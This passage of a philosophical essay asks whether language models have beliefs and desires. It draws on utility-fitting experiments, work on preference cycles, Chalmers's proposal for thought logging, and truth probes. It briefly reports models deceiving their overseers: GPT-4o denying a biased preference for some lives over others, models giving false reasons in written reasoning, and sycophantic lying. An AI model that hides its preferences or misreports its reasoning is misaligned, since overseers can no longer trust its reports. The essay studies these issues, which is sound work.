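Ramsey measured what people want by offering them gambles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried something similar with 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times in each order.

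Because a model may answer differently each time, the researchers assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have averages μx and μy and variances σx² and σy², the probability that the model chooses x is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, this gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The researchers chose the averages and variances that best fitted a model's answers, then checked whether they predicted its other answers.

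The fit improved as models became more capable. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. The largest models produced them in less than 1%. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, which Savage's theory requires it to equal. Probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations.

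Some of the utilities were disturbing. According to the fitted values, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this preference if asked directly. Direct and indirect verbal evidence can therefore conflict, and the researchers favour the indirect kind.

One objection is that the answers may depend on superficial features of the question. GPT-4o, for instance, chose whichever option came first when offered $3,000 or a car. But it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, so the researchers plausibly interpret its behaviour at $3,000 as indifference. They also reworded the questions, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and translated everything into six other languages. The fitted utilities stayed much the same, although the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

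*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) accepts that the preferences survive such changes of form, but argues that the context in which a company deploys a model can alter them. This is a different kind of instability, which people also show, since they may choose differently at work and at home.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, raise a more basic objection, which applies even when the wording and order stay fixed. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks, including which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They then tested whether a model that usually picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain.

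This is compatible with the good fit that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the formula can itself predict choices that break the rule. Suppose A and B have the averages and variances from the example above, so the model picks A over B 84% of the time, and C has an average of 0 and a variance of 8.5. The formula then predicts that the model picks B over C about 63% of the time and A over C about 75%. This breaks the rule, since 75% is less than 84%, but the ranking A, B, C still correctly predicts the more frequent choice in every pair.

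Models of this family are guaranteed to obey Chawla and colleagues' rule only if the random variation is the same for every item. Chawla and colleagues say that all such models obey it, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variation differ, so breaking the rule does not by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues' method. A cycle in a language model's usual choices would be a real problem for the method, and Chawla and colleagues report one. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

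They suggest that a model may have several consistent rankings and use a different one on different occasions. An election can produce a cycle in the same way, even if every voter is consistent. In their analysis, it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to explain one model's answers about the runaway car, but a single ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. Several models' answers about which isotope has the longer half-life also took more than one ranking to explain, so the pattern isn't limited to questions about values.

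If this is right, asking what the model wants may be like asking what a parliament wants. The idea also fits the view that one set of weights can produce several characters, each with its own goals. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, without saying why.

The greatest difficulty is that nothing happens when a model answers "A". Martha gets whichever she chooses, the opera or the washing up, but a model that chooses a kayak does not receive one. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

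*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, so the models' preferences do not necessarily motivate them. If desire is defined by its function, a state that determines answers to questionnaires and little else is at best a small part of a desire.

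### Chalmers's thought log

Truth probes concern something like belief, and fitted utilities something like desire. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants a system for *thought logging*, which would record all of an AI system's important attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

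Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to tell what it believes or wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even if we know the complete proposition, we also need to know the system's attitude toward it, because expecting a war is very different from aiming at one.

Chalmers presents the project as a version of Lewis's radical interpretation. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person that Lewis's method requires, but engineers know nearly everything about the computations of an AI system. They lack a complete theory of which computations amount to which attitudes, and he expects the project to take decades.

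He finds a different obstacle in each of the current methods:

- Researchers can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even advises visitors to fly there. But if they begin a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".
- Probes usually need a separate classifier for each proposition, and researchers need to know the truth to train them. A probe therefore can't discover a thought that nobody had anticipated, and it is unclear how to train one for goals.
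- *Sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features, can find things nobody was looking for. One found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. But most of these features seem to be concepts rather than propositions.
- Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a ready-made log. However, models sometimes give false reasons for their answers, and they probably leave a lot out.

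The first two methods also rest on different theories of content. Probes, like Dretske's early theory, rely on what a state carries information about, whereas editing relies on what the state causes. Chalmers thinks a complete theory will probably need both.

A further problem arises if content depends on a system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants' word "water" refers to that liquid, even if they are otherwise just like us. We could not tell the two cases apart from a log based only on a system's computations. Chalmers suggests including facts about the surroundings where possible, and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

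Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing *generalized* propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. A log of these could still be useful for safety. But listing "win" as a program's goal requires ruling out the mirror-image interpretation, on which the program wants to lose. To do this, Chalmers relies on the principle that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires, which he thinks is part of what believing and desiring are.

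### Single states, short descriptions and predictions

None of these experiments tests token identity. Everything a running model does is a change in some computer's hardware, so if it has beliefs, a physicalist will already take each one to be a physical state. Experiments can help identify that state. Marks and Tegmark provide the best evidence of this kind, because when they changed particular activations, the model's verdicts changed too. The probes in *Believe It or Not* and *Utility Engineering* only read the activations, so they don't show whether those activations cause the model's behavior.

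Truth probes are more relevant to Quine's demand for a reasonably short description. Llama 3.3 70B represents each token at each layer with 8,192 numbers, so a simple probe has 8,192 weights and a threshold. This is a long description, but it contains no mental words and, unlike a list joined by "or", it does not grow as we add more statements.

A probe resembles something Quine thought hopeless for people, a single rule that takes us from any sentence to the condition of perceiving that it is true. We apply the rule by giving a model the sentence and checking which side of the threshold the model's activations fall on. The resemblance is limited because the probe shows how the model responds to a sentence it is given, which is closer to Quine's disposition to say "Yes" than to a belief someone holds for fifty years without thinking about it. The failure on sycophantic lying also suggests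 that one rule will not cover every case, and the probe needs new weights for each new model.

Fitted utilities are another kind of short description. Mazeika and colleagues summarise a model's choices across the 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes with 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. Dennett would call this a real pattern in the model's behaviour. The summary doesn't pass Quine's test, because it describes the model's answers and not the states that produce them. Probes that predict the utilities from the model's activations are a step towards describing those states.

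The tests of generality and resistance to challenge mainly measure how well the intentional vocabulary predicts behaviour. If we know that document training has made a model "believe" that cakes bake at 450°F, we can predict its recipes, the oven software it writes and its replies to a critic from that alone. The word "believe" would mislead us about the model that both uses the inverse cube law and rejects it.

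"Wants" has done less well so far, because attributing wants to a model predicts its answers to questions about its preferences much better than it predicts the model's other behavior. If Martha said in every survey that she would rather have a kayak than ten dollars, but took the ten dollars whenever she was offered the choice, we would stop relying on the surveys.
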